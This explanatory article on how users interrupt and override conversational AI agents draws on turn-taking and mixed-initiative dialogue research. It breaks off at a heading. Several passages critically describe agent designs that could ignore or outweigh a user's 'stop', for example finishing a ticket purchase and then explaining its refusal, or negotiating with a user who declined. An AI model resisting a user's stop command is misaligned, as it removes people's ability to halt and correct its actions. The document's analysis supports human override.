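# Human interruption as a way to override conversational AI agents

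## The basic terms of turn-taking, interruption and override

A conversational AI agent is a program that people talk to, by voice or in writing, and that answers questions or carries out tasks. People often break in before the agent has finished, because it has misunderstood them or because they have changed their minds. If the agent then stops or departs from its plan, the person has overridden it. Designers can draw on half a century of research into how people interrupt each other. In *Conversation and its Structure*, a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recommend using concepts from human conversation to analyse conversations between people and language models, the text-generating programs behind most current agents. Some of these concepts apply to machines better than others.

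### Turns, the floor and the places where a turn may pass

A turn is a stretch of talk by one speaker before another takes over. The floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment. People need a way to pass the floor because it is difficult to speak and listen at the same time, as Skantze notes in *Turn-taking in Conversational Systems and Human-Robot Interaction* (2021).

The standard account of how people take turns in conversation comes from the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. They studied recordings of everyday talk and found that, overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time. Two people talking at once is common but brief, and most changes of speaker come with little or no gap. Unlike in a debate, nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand, so the speakers must be settling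 both as they go.

In the model that Sacks and colleagues propose, a speaker builds a turn out of units: a single word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence. A listener can usually tell what kind of unit is under way and roughly what it will take to finish it. The point at which the unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, meaning a place where the turn may pass to someone else. A new speaker has the right to one unit. At the end of that unit the following rules apply, in this order:

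1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by asking a named person a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If the current speaker has selected nobody and nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.

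If the current speaker does continue, the same rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until the turn passes.

Because of this ordering, speakers who want to choose the next speaker must do so before the unit ends, since after that anyone may start talking. Listeners who want the turn must start right at the end of the unit, or the current speaker may continue. Attempts to pass or take the turn therefore cluster near the ends of units, as does much of the overlap in conversation. For example, two listeners may start at once, or a speaker may add "please sir" to a question that the other person has already begun to answer.

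Under these rules, the speaker has the exclusive right to talk until the first possible completion of a unit, so a listener is not entitled to break in halfway through. A long sentence can delay that point considerably. An agent could read out a whole itinerary as one sentence without breaking the rules, and the user's objection might come too late to be useful.

Researchers measure the timing of a change of speaker with the floor-transfer offset, which *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) defines as the signed difference between the end of one speaker's talk and the start of the next speaker's. If the agent finishes at 10.0 seconds and the user starts at 10.2, the offset is +0.2 seconds, which is a gap. If the user starts at 9.7, the offset is −0.3 seconds, which is an overlap. A gap differs from a pause, which is a silence within one speaker's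 turn while that speaker still has the floor. Gaps and pauses can be equally long, so duration alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Overlap, backchannel, interruption and barge-in

Overlap is any stretch in which two parties speak at once, whether or not either wants the floor. Speakers ordinarily see no problem with much of it. Schegloff lists four such kinds in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000): starting just as the other person is finishing, saying "uh huh" or "mm hm" while the other person talks, helping with a word the speaker is searching for, and joining in things people do together, such as laughing or congratulating someone.

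"Mm hm" is a backchannel, a short sign that the listener is paying attention and isn't trying to take the floor. Conversation analysts often call it a continuer. By saying it, the listener shows that they think the speaker is in the middle of something longer, and passes up the chance to take a full turn.

Interruption is harder to define. *Towards A Conversation-Analytic Taxonomy of Speech Overlap* treats overlap as a product of ordinary turn-taking and interruption as a violation of conversational norms. Schegloff (2002), in *Accounts of Conduct in Interaction*, treats the two as only partly coinciding. When two people start speaking at the same instant, they overlap, but usually neither has interrupted the other. Someone who starts speaking while another person pauses mid-sentence may well be interrupting, even though only one voice is audible. Adults tell children not to interrupt even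 when the room is silent, because the children have not yet learned to hear that a story is still going on.

One of Schegloff's transcripts shows a speaker interrupting an exchange rather than a turn. Mike, who works in a used furniture store, asks its owner, Joe, how a hassock differs from an ottoman. Joe and a bystander, Vic, begin to answer at the same time. Mike tells Vic to wait, since the question was not for him. The question had given Joe the next turn, so Vic broke into the exchange even though he cut nobody's sentence short.

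For machines, the definition of interruption can leave out bad manners, since a user does an agent no wrong by cutting it off. An interruption is then an attempt to take the lead before the other party has finished or offered it. This definition does not require overlap, so it also covers a message that someone types to a text agent while the agent is silently working.

Barge-in is the engineers' term for a user speaking while a spoken dialogue system is still talking, though its meaning varies. In March 2004 Sturtevant (2004) complained on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list about the draft standard for telephone voice systems, VoiceXML 2.0. Under its "hotword" barge-in setting, the recorded prompt would keep playing until the caller's words completely matched a phrase on the system's list. Sturtevant had thought barge-in meant that the caller interrupts a prompt. *A Harness for Synthesizing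 Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* uses the term more narrowly, for speech that contests the floor, which excludes backchannels and remarks to a third person. The broad sense is better suited to a discussion of override because it doesn't presuppose a judgement about what the user meant, which a system can get wrong.

Current tests of speech models cover several of these cases. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) includes four: the user interrupts with a new request, gives a brief backchannel such as "uh-huh", speaks to somebody else, or stays quiet while other people talk in the background. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) evaluates models on the first two, and counts it as correct to stop and address the new words after an interruption but to continue speaking after a backchannel.

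### From fixed menus to agents that act

Early task systems left the user little to interrupt. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026), industry followed the pattern set by GUS, a 1977 travel planner, for more than thirty years. The simplest commercial systems of this type ask questions until they have every detail they need, look up the answer in a database, and report it. Telephone systems worked through menus and forms in much the same way. O'Reilly's VoiceXML guide, *Mixed initiative forms*, classed almost all the applications then in production as computer-directed and predicted that the next generation would be mixed-initiative, meaning that either the caller or the computer can drive the conversation (leading the talk can be further distinguished from leading the task). Even rigid systems could let callers reach a person. In an example from the VoiceXML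 2.0 standard, published by the W3C consortium, the computer twice fails to understand a caller, who then says "Operator" and is transferred. Later speech systems were more flexible. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from Google Duplex, which phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings in a 2018 demonstration, to OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, after which users came to expect that they could interrupt a voice model mid-sentence. A full-duplex system listens while it talks, and more than a dozen products and research models with quite different designs are now presented as full-duplex. Some can also operate other software during a conversation, which is known as tool calling. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) mentions VoiceChat as an example.

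When an agent can call tools, the user may have to interrupt it to object to an action. A frame-based system asked its questions before acting, and often checked with one such as "Is that correct?" before going further, which gave the user a natural moment to object. An agent that acts while it talks, or while the user waits in silence, may offer no such moment.

### Override and what it can stop

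Override is the user's power to make a system stop or change what it is doing, contrary to its current plan. The user can send a steering message, which changes a task under way without ending it, or a stop command, which must halt the system regardless of how the system assesses the command.

Interruption therefore differs from override. A user who breaks in to ask what a word means has interrupted the agent without overriding it. Interrupting a person also does not guarantee that they will stop talking. The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes "cause to stop" in its definition of interrupting, but Schegloff objects that one speaker cannot bring this about alone, since the other may keep talking and which of them stops depends on what both do. If an agent could also keep talking when interrupted, its users would be able to interrupt it but would have no override.

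Three different processes may be running when the user breaks in.

Speech is the most noticeable thing an interruption can stop. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* measures stop latency, the time from when the user starts to interrupt to when the model stops speaking. This measure is useful but covers only speech, and an agent can stop speaking immediately while it continues working.

A language model generates the words that a voice agent speaks. It produces them piece by piece, and many models first write out reasoning that the user may never see. The agent may already have generated several sentences beyond the one the user is hearing. If generation continues after the user corrects the agent, the new text will still build on the premise the user rejected. This is usually easy to fix, because the system can discard the text.

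An agent can also act in the world, for example by sending a request to an airline, deleting a file or paying a bill. A stop signal can keep an action from starting and can sometimes abort one in progress, but it cannot undo a completed one. That takes a further action, such as a cancellation, which may cost money or be impossible.

### A voice agent that books while it talks

Suppose a voice agent is reading out a travel plan while it books the trip. It has reserved the hotel and is buying a plane ticket for the 14th. As it describes the flight, the user says one of four things.

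| The user says | What it is | Speech | Generation | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mm-hm" | Backchannel | Continues | Continues | Continue |
| "which airport?" | Interruption that asks for clarification | Breaks off, answers, returns to the plan | Turns to the answer, keeps the rest of the plan | May continue, if the answer is acceptable to the user |
| "no, the 15th" | Steering message | Breaks off, confirms the new date | Drops the old plan and makes a new one | The purchase for the 14th halts; the trip goes ahead on new dates |
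| "stop" | Stop command | Ends | Ends | No new action starts; any action in progress halts if it still can |

All four are barge-ins, and the microphone picks up each one as about a second of speech over the agent's own voice, but only the "mm-hm" changes nothing.

The entry for "which airport?" is the least certain, because a request for information can lead to a change of task. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) includes part of a phone call between a human travel agent and a client who needs to return from Seattle on 15 May. The agent has just started on the return flights ("There's two non-stops") when the client talks over the agent to ask what day of the week the 15th is. It is a Friday. In the next turn, the client considers staying until Sunday, and the agent moves on to Sunday's flights. A software agent that answered the question but kept buying the ticket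 for the 15th would have bought the wrong ticket.

The scope of the correction "No, the 15th" is unclear. The user has corrected the date of the flight but hasn't mentioned the hotel, which may now be booked for one night too many. The agent has to work out whether the correction also applies to the hotel, or ask.

The agent doesn't have to work this out when the user says "stop," but stopping doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The hotel room is still reserved, and cancelling it would be a new action when the user has just told the agent to stop acting.

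## Who leads the talk and who leads the task

When a user says "no, the 15th" to a voice agent booking a trip, the user changes both what the two are talking about and the trip itself. Dialogue researchers call the lead in an interaction "initiative", hence the term mixed-initiative. Having the initiative is different from having the turn. Traum explains the difference in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction* using chess and go, where the players always alternate. A player has the initiative when free to use the next move for their own plans, and lacks it when the opponent's last move forces a reply. Similarly, someone answering a question has the turn, but the person who asked it has the initiative.

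Kersey (2008) points out in *Impact of Initiative on Collaborative Problem Solving* that researchers do not agree on a more exact definition of initiative. They disagree mainly about whether there is one lead or two. Those who see two distinguish dialogue initiative, the lead in deciding what to talk about now, from task initiative, the lead in deciding what to do.

### Assigning control to each utterance

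Whittaker and Stenton (1988), in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, tracked a single lead, which they called control. They transcribed four phone calls, 450 turns in all, in which an expert helped clients with software problems. They sorted the utterances into four types and gave each type a rule for who has control:

- **Assertion.** The speaker states a fact, or answers yes or no. The speaker has control, unless the assertion answers a question.
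- **Command.** The speaker tries to get the listener to do something, however politely ("What I would do if I were you is..."). The speaker has control.
- **Question.** The speaker asks for information. The speaker has control, unless the question directly follows a question or command from the other person, because it is then usually a request to clarify.
- **Prompt.** The speaker says something with no content of its own, such as "uh-huh". The listener has control.

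If a turn contains several utterances, only the last one counts. Here are the rules applied to the travel example:

| Utterance | Type | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says "Your flight leaves on the 14th." | Assertion, not an answer | Agent |
| The user says "mm-hm." | Prompt | Agent |
| The agent says "It leaves at nine." | Assertion, not an answer | Agent |
| The user asks "Which airport?" | Question that follows an assertion | User |
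| The agent says "Oakland." | Assertion that answers a question | User |
| The user says "Okay." | Prompt | Agent |
| The agent says "You have an aisle seat." | Assertion, not an answer | Agent |
| The user says "No, the 15th." | Command | User |
| The agent asks "The 15th?" | Question that follows a command | User |

"No, the 15th" could also be an assertion that corrects a fact, but the user gets control either way. The rules are simple enough that Kersey roughly automated them for typed chat between students. The program labelled a turn a question if it ended in a question mark, a command if it began with a verb, a prompt if it was on a list of common prompts, and an assertion otherwise.

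The rules work well for finding the structure of finished conversations, which was Whittaker and Stenton's aim. In the conversations they studied, control stayed with one person for 6.63 turns on average. The rules would work badly for deciding who is in charge of a live agent. "Stop" is a command, so it gives the user control, but the agent could immediately take control back by remarking that the fare goes up at midnight. If the user said "Stop. Okay," only the "okay" would count, and because it is a prompt, control would go to the agent.

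### How control changes hands

Control shifted 56 times in the four calls. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, sort such shifts into three types:

- **Abdication.** The person in control utters only a prompt, and the other takes over. This accounted for 21 of the shifts.
- **Repetition or summary.** The person in control adds nothing new, which suggests that they have finished. One client told the expert that he had filed some routines "as DS", waited for the expert to confirm it, and then just repeated "DS". There were 15 shifts of this type.
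- **Interruption.** The other person takes control without any such signal. This happened 20 times.

In the travel example, the user interrupts with "Which airport?", abdicates with "Okay" and interrupts again with "No, the 15th". The user doesn't have to talk over the agent to do any of these.

The mix of types depends on what the two people are doing. Walker and Whittaker compared advice calls with conversations in which an instructor told an apprentice how to assemble a plastic water pump. The instructors had control in 91% of turns, compared with 51% and 60% for the experts in the two sets of advice calls. Instructors also rarely gave up control by repeating or summarising, so apprentices had to break in to speak. Apprentices made 73% of the interruptions in their conversations, while clients made 29% of those in the advice calls. An agent that reads out a long plan without pausing to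 sum up is much like these instructors, and its users will probably have to interrupt it more.

Walker and Whittaker also observe that a listener can seize control at any point, so whoever has control has it because the other person allows it. A person can do the same with a machine only if its designers have made it give way.

### Leading the talk without leading the task

Chu-Carroll and Brown argue in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that tracking a single lead is not enough. In their example, a student tells an adviser that they plan to take a natural language processing course to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. If the adviser just names Dr. Smith, the student keeps the lead. The adviser might instead object that the student hasn't taken the AI course that this one requires, and might also recommend a different course for the requirement.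 Whittaker and Stenton's rules give the adviser control as soon as the adviser objects, with or without a recommendation, but an adviser who only objects leaves the student to work out what to do next.

Chu-Carroll and Brown therefore distinguish task initiative from dialogue initiative. A speaker has the task initiative when directly proposing actions, which can be steps towards the goal ("Let's send engine E2 to Corning") or ways of going about the problem ("Let's look at the first problem first"). A speaker has the dialogue initiative when taking the conversational lead to establish a shared belief, such as that a proposal won't work. Anyone who takes over the task initiative also takes over the dialogue initiative, because proposing an action involves seeking agreement on it. The adviser who objects without recommending anything has taken only the dialogue initiative.

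A user's remarks to the travel agent can be divided the same way. A user who asks "Which airport?" takes over the talk, and one who says "no, the 15th" takes over the task as well. A user who says "skip the seat details" overrides what the agent is saying but does not change its bookings. "Stop" is harder to classify because the user takes the task away from the agent without proposing an action, and may not have one in mind or be ready to lead the task.

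Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from TRAINS91 to see how often one person leads the talk while the other leads the task. TRAINS91 is a set of conversations in which two people plan rail shipments, one as the manager and the other playing a computer system.

| | Manager leads the task | "System" leads the task |
|---|---|---|
| Manager leads the talk | 727 turns (69.8%) | 4 turns (0.4%) |
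| "System" leads the talk | 274 turns (26.3%) | 37 turns (3.5%) |

Different speakers led the talk and the task in about a quarter of the turns. In nearly all of these, the "system" led the talk while the manager still led the task, as when the "system" pointed out that a route was blocked. This division would be sensible for a software agent too, since the agent can raise a problem and leave the decision to the user. But in airline reservation calls that Chu-Carroll and Brown also labelled, the travel agent led the task in 58% of turns. Clients who let the travel agent lead the task have to take back the lead when they want something changed.

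### Whether people can tell who leads the task

The distinction is of limited use if people cannot apply it consistently. Two more coders labelled about a tenth of the TRAINS91 dialogues, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured the agreement among all three coders with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement due to chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. By a common convention, a kappa of at least 0.67 allows tentative conclusions, and one above 0.8 counts as good. The coders reached 0.69 for dialogue initiative but only 0.57 for task initiative.

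Chu-Carroll and Brown respond that kappa is unreliable when one category is far more common than the other, and the manager had the task initiative in 96% of turns. In an example from *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004), two coders who agree on 90 items out of 100 have a kappa of 0.80 if they use both labels equally often, but −0.048 if 95% of their labels fall in one category. If the sample that all three coders labelled was as unbalanced as the rest of TRAINS91, a kappa of 0.57 means that they agreed on about 97% of turns for task initiative, compared with about 87% for dialogue initiative.

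This defence is only partly convincing. Coders who always wrote "manager" would agree on every turn but miss every turn in which the other person led the task. A designer of user override cares most about the rare turns in which the task lead changes, and high overall agreement doesn't show how well the coders identified those. Chu-Carroll and Brown expected a higher kappa from more balanced dialogues but left that test for later.

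Kersey's results are more encouraging. Two coders labelled 1,449 utterances by pairs of students working on programming problems, and reached a kappa of 0.77 for dialogue initiative and 0.68 for task initiative. Kersey's definition of task initiative was broader and could include explaining what a piece of code does, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing. The distinction between dialogue and task initiative seems real, but kappa was lower for task initiative in both studies. Since trained coders often disagree about who is leading the task, an agent would sometimes do better to ask whether the user has taken over than to infer it from the user's wording.

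### Treating "stop" as evidence

Chu-Carroll and Brown also built a program that predicts who will lead the task and who will lead the dialogue in the next turn. On TRAINS91, it was right 99.1% of the time about task initiative and 87.8% of the time about dialogue initiative. Always predicting no change would be right 96.8% and 74.9% of the time, so the program's gain was small for task initiative and much larger for dialogue initiative. In the airline calls, the program was right 95.2% of the time about the task and 84.6% of the time about the dialogue, compared with 92.8% and 74.4% for always predicting no change.

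The predictions depend on cues that the researchers had marked by hand in the transcripts. Some cues are explicit, such as "Let me handle this one". Others are prompts, repetitions, questions and silences at the end of an utterance. The rest are flaws in a proposal, which the listener can find only by checking the proposal against what they privately know. The program missed 6 of the 11 changes of task lead that followed such a flaw. Many overrides will be of this kind, as when a user says "no, the 15th" because they know something about the trip that the agent doesn't.

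To combine the cues, the program uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for weighing evidence in which some of the weight can remain undecided. Suppose that the evidence so far gives 0.5 to the agent having the lead and leaves 0.5 undecided. The user then says something that gives 0.8 to the user and leaves 0.2 undecided. The method multiplies each weight from before by each weight from the new cue:

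| | New cue: user (0.8) | New cue: undecided (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before: agent (0.5) | 0.40, contradiction | 0.10 for the agent |
| Before: undecided (0.5) | 0.40 for the user | 0.10 undecided |

The agent and the user can't both have the lead, so the method discards the 0.40. The other three products add up to 0.60. Dividing each by 0.60 gives about 0.67 for the user, 0.17 for the agent and 0.17 undecided, so the program would predict that the user leads next. This example is slightly simplified, because Chu-Carroll and Brown give no starting weight to the undecided case. With starting weights of 0.5 for the agent and 0.5 for the user, the same cue gives 0.83 for the user and 0.17 for the agent.

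The program learns how much weight to give each cue. At first the cues favour no one and have no effect. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure shifts some of the weight of the cues involved towards whoever actually had the lead. In the most accurate version, cues with a record of correct predictions are exempt from this adjustment, so that a few exceptions do not weaken a reliable cue.

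This would be a poor way to handle a stop command, though it is a reasonable way to predict who will speak to what. Suppose the agent has been leading for a long time and starts with a weight of 0.95, against 0.05 for the user. The user says "stop", and the program gives this cue a weight of 0.8. The result is 0.79 for the agent and 0.21 for the user, so the agent carries on. A cue of that weight fails to stop the agent whenever the agent starts with more than five sixths of the total. The user would therefore find it hardest to stop the agent when it had been in charge the longest.

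A designer could fix this by giving "stop" a weight of 1. The user would then win whatever the starting weights, unless those gave the user zero, in which case the method gives no result. But with a weight of 1, "stop" settles who has the lead regardless of the earlier evidence, so a simple rule that the agent stops when told to would have the same effect. Evidence still matters for deciding whether the user said "stop" and said it to the agent.

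*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), a position paper on systems that act without being asked, presents a current form of the evidence-weighing approach. It describes mixed initiative as "initiative regulation under uncertainty", in which the system continuously uses evidence about the user, the task and the risk to decide who should act, when, and how strongly to intervene. This may suit an agent that is deciding whether to offer help, but once the user has overridden the agent, it is no longer up to the agent to decide who should act.

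### The person who opened the subject

Strayer and Heeman, in *Reconciling Initiative and Discourse Structure*, see no need to track the lead from turn to turn. They tie it instead to discourse segments, which are stretches of conversation with a single purpose. Segments can contain smaller ones, so a conversation about a trip may contain one about the flight, which may contain a question about the airport. Whoever opens a segment keeps the lead in it, even when the other person contributes.

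One of their examples shows why this is appealing. A speaker planning a shipment had got as far as "back to Bath by" when the other person supplied "by noon", and the speaker then finished the sentence with the same words. Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, the helper made an assertion and so took control. It is more natural to think that the helper was following closely while the first speaker kept the lead.

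Strayer and Heeman tested their idea on three TRAINS dialogues. The person who opened a segment kept the lead throughout in 77 of 91 segments, including all 45 meant to clear something up. After the other person contributed something of substance, the next contribution that showed initiative came within the same segment in 17 cases. In 14 of these, the lead went back to the opener, usually at once. They argue that Chu-Carroll and Brown's model would wrongly leave the lead with the other person. This is a little unfair, because one cue in that model returns the lead after an interruption has served its purpose. The study was small, and one author did all the coding.

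Later work from the same group supports the idea. In *Control in task-oriented dialogues*, Heeman, Yang and Strayer (2003) found evidence that people can contribute to a segment without taking control of it. In *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues*, Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead (2004) distinguished initiative, which either party may show, from control, which belongs to whoever opened the segment. They called this restricted initiative because people cannot take the lead whenever they like.

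Yang and Heeman acknowledge in *Exploring initiative strategies using computer simulation* (2007) that observing people does not explain why they behave this way. Their earlier simulations, in *Using computer simulation to compare two models of mixed-initiative* (2004), compared restricted initiative with an arrangement in which either party could take control at any point. The solutions were about equally good, but restricted initiative took less communication. People may therefore follow the convention because it saves effort.

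For small corrections, an agent could usefully follow it too. If the agent is reading out the plan and the user says "no, the 15th", the agent can change the date and continue without waiting for the user to hand back the lead. "Stop" causes trouble because the agent opened the segment describing the flight, so "stop" would count as a contribution from the other party, and the lead would then return to the agent. The user needs to be able to stop the agent no matter who opened the subject. For this trip, one could argue that the user can close everything inside the larger segment because they opened it by asking for the trip. That argument would not cover an agent that had noticed a cheap fare and started the conversation itself.

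### Being obliged to respond

Traum and Allen argue in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* that shared goals cannot explain all of conversation. When a stranger asks, "Do you have the time?", the person asked will normally answer, despite having no plan in common with the stranger and perhaps not caring whether the stranger finds out. Traum and Allen propose that a question creates an obligation to respond, even if the listener would prefer not to give the answer. For example, a politician at a press conference is still obliged to respond to reporters, even when determined to reveal nothing.

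On this view, people are meeting obligations when they follow someone else's lead and pursuing their own goals when they take the lead. Traum suggests that how readily a party gives up the initiative depends on how much weight it gives to obligations and to goals. Traum and Allen built a program on this basis for TRAINS-93, a computer system that helped a user plan rail shipments. The program repeatedly went through a list of possible next actions, starting with its obligations, then whatever it already intended to say, with its larger goals near the end. As a result, it gave up the initiative whenever the user tried to take it, and worked on its own goals when it had no obligations to the user.

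That is close to what a user needs from an override, but it falls short in the details. Traum and Allen's rules oblige the listener only to address a request, by accepting or rejecting it and making the decision known. The program checks whether the request is reasonable and rejects it if not. The obligation also arises only after the program has decided to acknowledge what the user said, and the program finishes its selected task before it checks for obligations again. An agent built the same way that is told "stop" while buying a ticket could complete the purchase and then explain why it rejected the request.

 

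An agent with the right to refuse might also try to change the user's mind. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot called MICoBot asks people for help with physical tasks and negotiates if they decline. Negotiation raised the share of requests people accepted from 55% to 86%. This is useful when a robot needs help, but a user who has said "stop" should not have to negotiate.

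Even so, the obligation view describes an override better than the others, because it covers what a party must do regardless of its own goals. The control rules and the segment account describe who has the lead, and the evidence model predicts who will have it next. Traum and Allen's rule for requests already suits most steering messages. An agent that hears "no, the 15th" may have to answer that the 15th is sold out, or ask about the hotel, but it must hold off buying the ticket for the 14th in the meantime.

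A stop command needs a stricter rule, one that requires the agent to comply and not merely reply, and that the agent cannot break. An agent can break Traum and Allen's obligations by putting its own goals first and accepting that it has violated a norm. Traum and Allen considered a design by Shoham and Tennenholtz in which agents cannot violate the social laws, but rejected it because an obligation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. That is true of people, but Shoham and Tennenholtz's design is better for a stop command.

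## When people interrupt and how the clash is settled

Twenty of the 56 control shifts in the software support calls were interruptions. Whittaker and Stenton concluded that people interrupt when they see an obstacle and signal that they have finished when their plans are succeeding. They also tried to specify the obstacles precisely.

### What makes a listener break in

A support call succeeds only if the expert has true and sufficient information about the problem, and a workable plan that the client can follow. According to Whittaker and Stenton, a listener who notices that one of these conditions isn't met will interrupt, which gives four rules. The right-hand column shows what a user might say to a voice agent that is booking a trip.

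| What is wrong | The listener interrupts if... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing information | they believe a relevant fact and think that the speaker disbelieves it or doesn't know it | "The conference has moved to the 15th." |
| Ambiguous information | they find the speaker's statement relevant but ambiguous | "Which airport?" |
| An obstacle to the plan | they know something that stands in the way of the plan, or know that part of it is already done | "I've already got a hotel." |
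| An unclear plan | they find a statement about the plan ambiguous | "Are you booking one night or two?" |

The 20 interruptions fell into three groups:

- **Vital facts (6).** The client broke in to contradict the expert (four times) or to add something the expert seemed not to know (twice).
- **Reversions (8).** The expert took control back after the client had supplied a fact or objected to a plan or an explanation.
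- **Clarifications (6).** One party broke in to check what the other had just said, as in "So if you put in a...?"

The rules fit the vital facts and the clarifications well, but not all of the reversions. When one client complained that a procedure took a long time, the expert did point out an obstacle, replying that short cuts could leave him with "no system at all". But when another client remarked that a warning message was new, the expert took control back with "That's right, it's a new warning at 4.0", which didn't correct or clarify anything. He seems to have resumed the lead once the client had made his point.

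In five of the eight reversions, the expert accepted or rejected what the client had said with a word such as "right" or "no". A voice agent could do the same after "no, the 15th", so the user knows the correction has registered before the agent continues.

Interruptions seldom changed the subject. Five judges decided whether each of the 56 shifts came with a new topic. By majority vote, 90% of the interruptions stayed on the old topic, compared with 57% of the shifts that followed a prompt and 67% of those that followed a repetition or summary. All five judges agreed on only 24 of the 56 shifts, so these percentages are rough. Walker and Whittaker found support for them in pronoun use. In ten calls to a radio programme about money, 7 of the 34 third-person pronouns that came after an interruption referred to something mentioned before it. After an abdication, where the person in control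 had given up the lead with a prompt, only 1 of 106 did. An agent therefore needs to remember what it was saying when the user broke in, so that it can understand "Make it the 15th" as a change to the flight it was describing.

Whittaker and Stenton derived the rules from the same 20 interruptions that the rules explain, all from one kind of call, so the good fit is not independent evidence for the rules. The rules also depend on what the listener believes, which a machine cannot observe, so an agent could not use them to predict that a particular user will object to the 14th. A designer could still use them to have the agent start with the details that the user is most likely to know better than the agent does. Walker and Whittaker go further and treat the lack of an interruption as a sign that the listener has no objection, which is risky to assume of a user who may not be paying attention.

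### Why the follower has to interrupt

Walker and Whittaker expected the apprentices in the pump-assembly conversations never to have control, since both people believed that the instructor already knew everything the job required. But control still changed hands, and when it did, the cause was more often an interruption than in the advice calls:

| | Money advice | Software support | Pump, by telephone | Pump, by keyboard |
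|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the expert had control | 60% | 51% | 91% | 91% |
| Shifts by abdication | 38% | 38% | 45% | 28% |
| Shifts by repetition or summary | 23% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| Shifts by interruption | 38% | 36% | 48% | 67% |

In many of the interruptions, the apprentice was having trouble with a part and needed the instructor to wait, not to change the plan ("Not there yet - ouch yep it's there"). Others came when the assembly began to go wrong, as when a joint that should have been a little loose did not fit tightly at all. In both cases the instructor knew how to build a pump, but only the apprentice knew what state this one was in.

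In the advice calls, both people expected the client to contribute, so they used summaries to make openings for each other. The instructors had no reason to expect the apprentices to contribute and made few such openings, so the apprentices did most of the interrupting.

The keyboard figure shows that this does not depend on people talking over each other. Walker and Whittaker connect the difference between the two media with earlier findings that people who can speak break a task into smaller steps, which gives them more natural points to hand over. The 67% is imprecise because it comes from only five keyboard conversations, with 224 turns in all. If the pattern holds, users of text agents will have even fewer openings than users of voice agents.

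People who work with software agents are in a similar position. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to judge who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. So the agent leads while it carries out the work, and a user who sees that something is wrong has to interrupt, as the apprentices did. But users have a stronger claim to be heard, because the apprentices did not choose the goal and the users mostly did.

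### When both try to lead at once

An interruption can meet resistance if the other person wants to keep talking. Yang and Heeman (2007) studied what happens then in *Avoiding and Resolving Initiative Conflicts in Dialogue*. They define an initiative conflict as an overlap in which both people try to direct the conversation and at least one fails. An attempt fails if the speaker abandons it or the other person ignores it. Answers and acknowledgements do not count as attempts to direct the conversation, as in Whittaker and Stenton's rules.

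They looked for conflicts in two sets of recordings. In eight of the TRAINS dialogues, one person had a shipping problem to solve and the other, playing the "system", knew how long everything took. In six other dialogues, pairs of players who could not see each other worked together to assemble a poker hand. From time to time the computer prompted one player to find out whether the other had a certain picture on the screen, and gave that player 10, 25 or 40 seconds to do it.

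| | TRAINS | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recordings | About 45 minutes | About 90 minutes |
| Overlaps | 142 | 383 |
| Initiative conflicts | 28 | 103 |
| Conflicts analysed | 25 | 90 |
| Average time between the two speakers' starts | 0.14 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Average duration of the conflict | 0.33 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| Conflicts over within half a second | 96% | 73% |

Only about a fifth of the overlaps in TRAINS and just over a quarter of those in the card game were conflicts. Most of the rest involved an answer, an acknowledgement or another utterance whose speaker wasn't trying to take the lead. Yang and Heeman left out 16 conflicts that involved three utterances, in which someone started speaking before the previous utterance ended.

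The second speaker usually started almost as soon as the first. The gap was under 0.3 seconds in 88% of the TRAINS conflicts and 75% of those in the card game. A typical statement or question lasted much longer, 2.6 seconds in TRAINS and 1.6 in the game. If people had ignored whether someone else was speaking, their starts would have been spread throughout the other person's sentence. Yang and Heeman conclude that people try to avoid conflicts, and that most conflicts happen by accident, when both people start before either could react to the other.

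The second speaker started more than half a second after the first in only 12 conflicts. Four of these second speakers had something urgent to say, as when a player's time was running out, six had misread a pause, and two just cut in. In one of the misread pauses, a player said "I have two aces" as though the sentence were complete. By the time the player added "and a seven" about half a second later, the other had begun to speak.

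The picture game tested the effect of urgency more directly. Players started 8 of 33 games (24%) with a conflict when they had 10 seconds to finish, 5 of 36 (14%) when they had 25 seconds, and 3 of 33 (9%) when they had 40 seconds. This trend is consistent with people interrupting only when waiting would put them at a greater disadvantage, but the numbers are so small that even the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

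The 12 late starts matter more for user override than the accidents do. A user who says "stop" in the middle of the agent's sentence has heard the agent and is speaking anyway. Yang and Heeman's recordings contain very few such cases, so their findings on how conflicts end apply mainly to people who started speaking at nearly the same moment.

### Who gives way

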